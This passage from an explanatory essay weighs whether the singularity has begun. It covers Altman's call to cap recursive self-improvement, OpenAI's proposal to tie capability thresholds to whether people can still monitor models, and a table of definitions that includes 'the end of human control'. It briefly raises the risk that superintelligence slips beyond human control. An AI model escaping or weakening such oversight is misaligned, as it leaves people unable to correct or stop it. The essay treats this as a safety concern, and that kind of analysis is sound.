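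Altman and Jackson could therefore agree about every fact and still give different answers. In *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*, van Rooyen (2026) reports a different kind of dispute, in which two South African experts agreed on the test but not on whether AI had met it. By Chalmers's criterion, this dispute is substantive because it would continue even if they stopped using the word "singularity".

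### A call for limits

In the December podcast, Altman also said he was not highly confident that people could "push the button on full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) and have nothing go wrong, so he wanted limits on how fast and how far it could go. He called himself a natural accelerationist and said he had come to this view with regret.

Altman expects self-improvement, thinks it might lead to harm, and wants to limit its speed to prevent that harm. His position is coherent only if self-improvement can cause harm but doesn't have to. A speed limit would make no sense if self-improvement were dangerous by definition, and would be unnecessary if it were safe by definition.

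A week earlier, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, had proposed a different kind of limit, on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their argument that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Because this danger depends on how capable machines are, however they become so, a limit on ability would cover even a superintelligence that human engineers built slowly, which a limit on self-improvement would not.

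*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's proposal for limits that could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. To measure progress, OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure about what comes next as someone choosing between ten equally likely words.

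Perplexity is easy to compare between models, but the limits are supposed to be relative to people, so someone would have to work out what score makes a model too capable for people to monitor. Constantin notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if a company broke it.

### One set of facts, many verdicts

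By early December 2026, AI systems outperformed people at many tasks and had made discoveries in mathematics and cryptography, but they still did worse than people at some work that needs judgement. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI, while people still directed the research. The American economy was growing far more slowly than 20 percent a year. Companies could still stop their own systems, and Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September. The table applies each definition to these facts.

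| The singularity is ... | The fact that matters most | Has it begun? |
|---|---|---|
| The arrival of AGI | Chatbots reached DeepMind's "emerging" level in 2023, but Hassabis expects AGI in 2028 or 2029 | Depends on the threshold |
| The arrival of superintelligence | People still do better at some work that needs judgement | No |
| Recursive self-improvement, with people involved | AI probably caused most of Anthropic's acceleration | Probably |
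| Recursive self-improvement without people | People still set priorities and start training runs | No |
| An intelligence explosion | The pace has doubled once, and nobody knows whether it will keep rising | Not established |
| Change too fast for people to follow | AI research has sped up sharply, but the wider economy has not | Perhaps in a few fields |
| A prediction horizon | Altman will not predict 2029 with confidence, but he and Hassabis still make forecasts that people can check | Not in general |
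| Economic growth above 20 percent a year | The American economy is growing far more slowly than that | No |
| A quantity reaching infinity | None has, and von Foerster's date passed in November | No |
| People merging with AI, as Kurzweil expects by 2045 | People use AI but have not multiplied their own intelligence with it | No |
| A break in human history | Only later generations can tell whether the old patterns ended here | Too early to tell |
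| The end of human control | Companies can still pause their most capable models | No |
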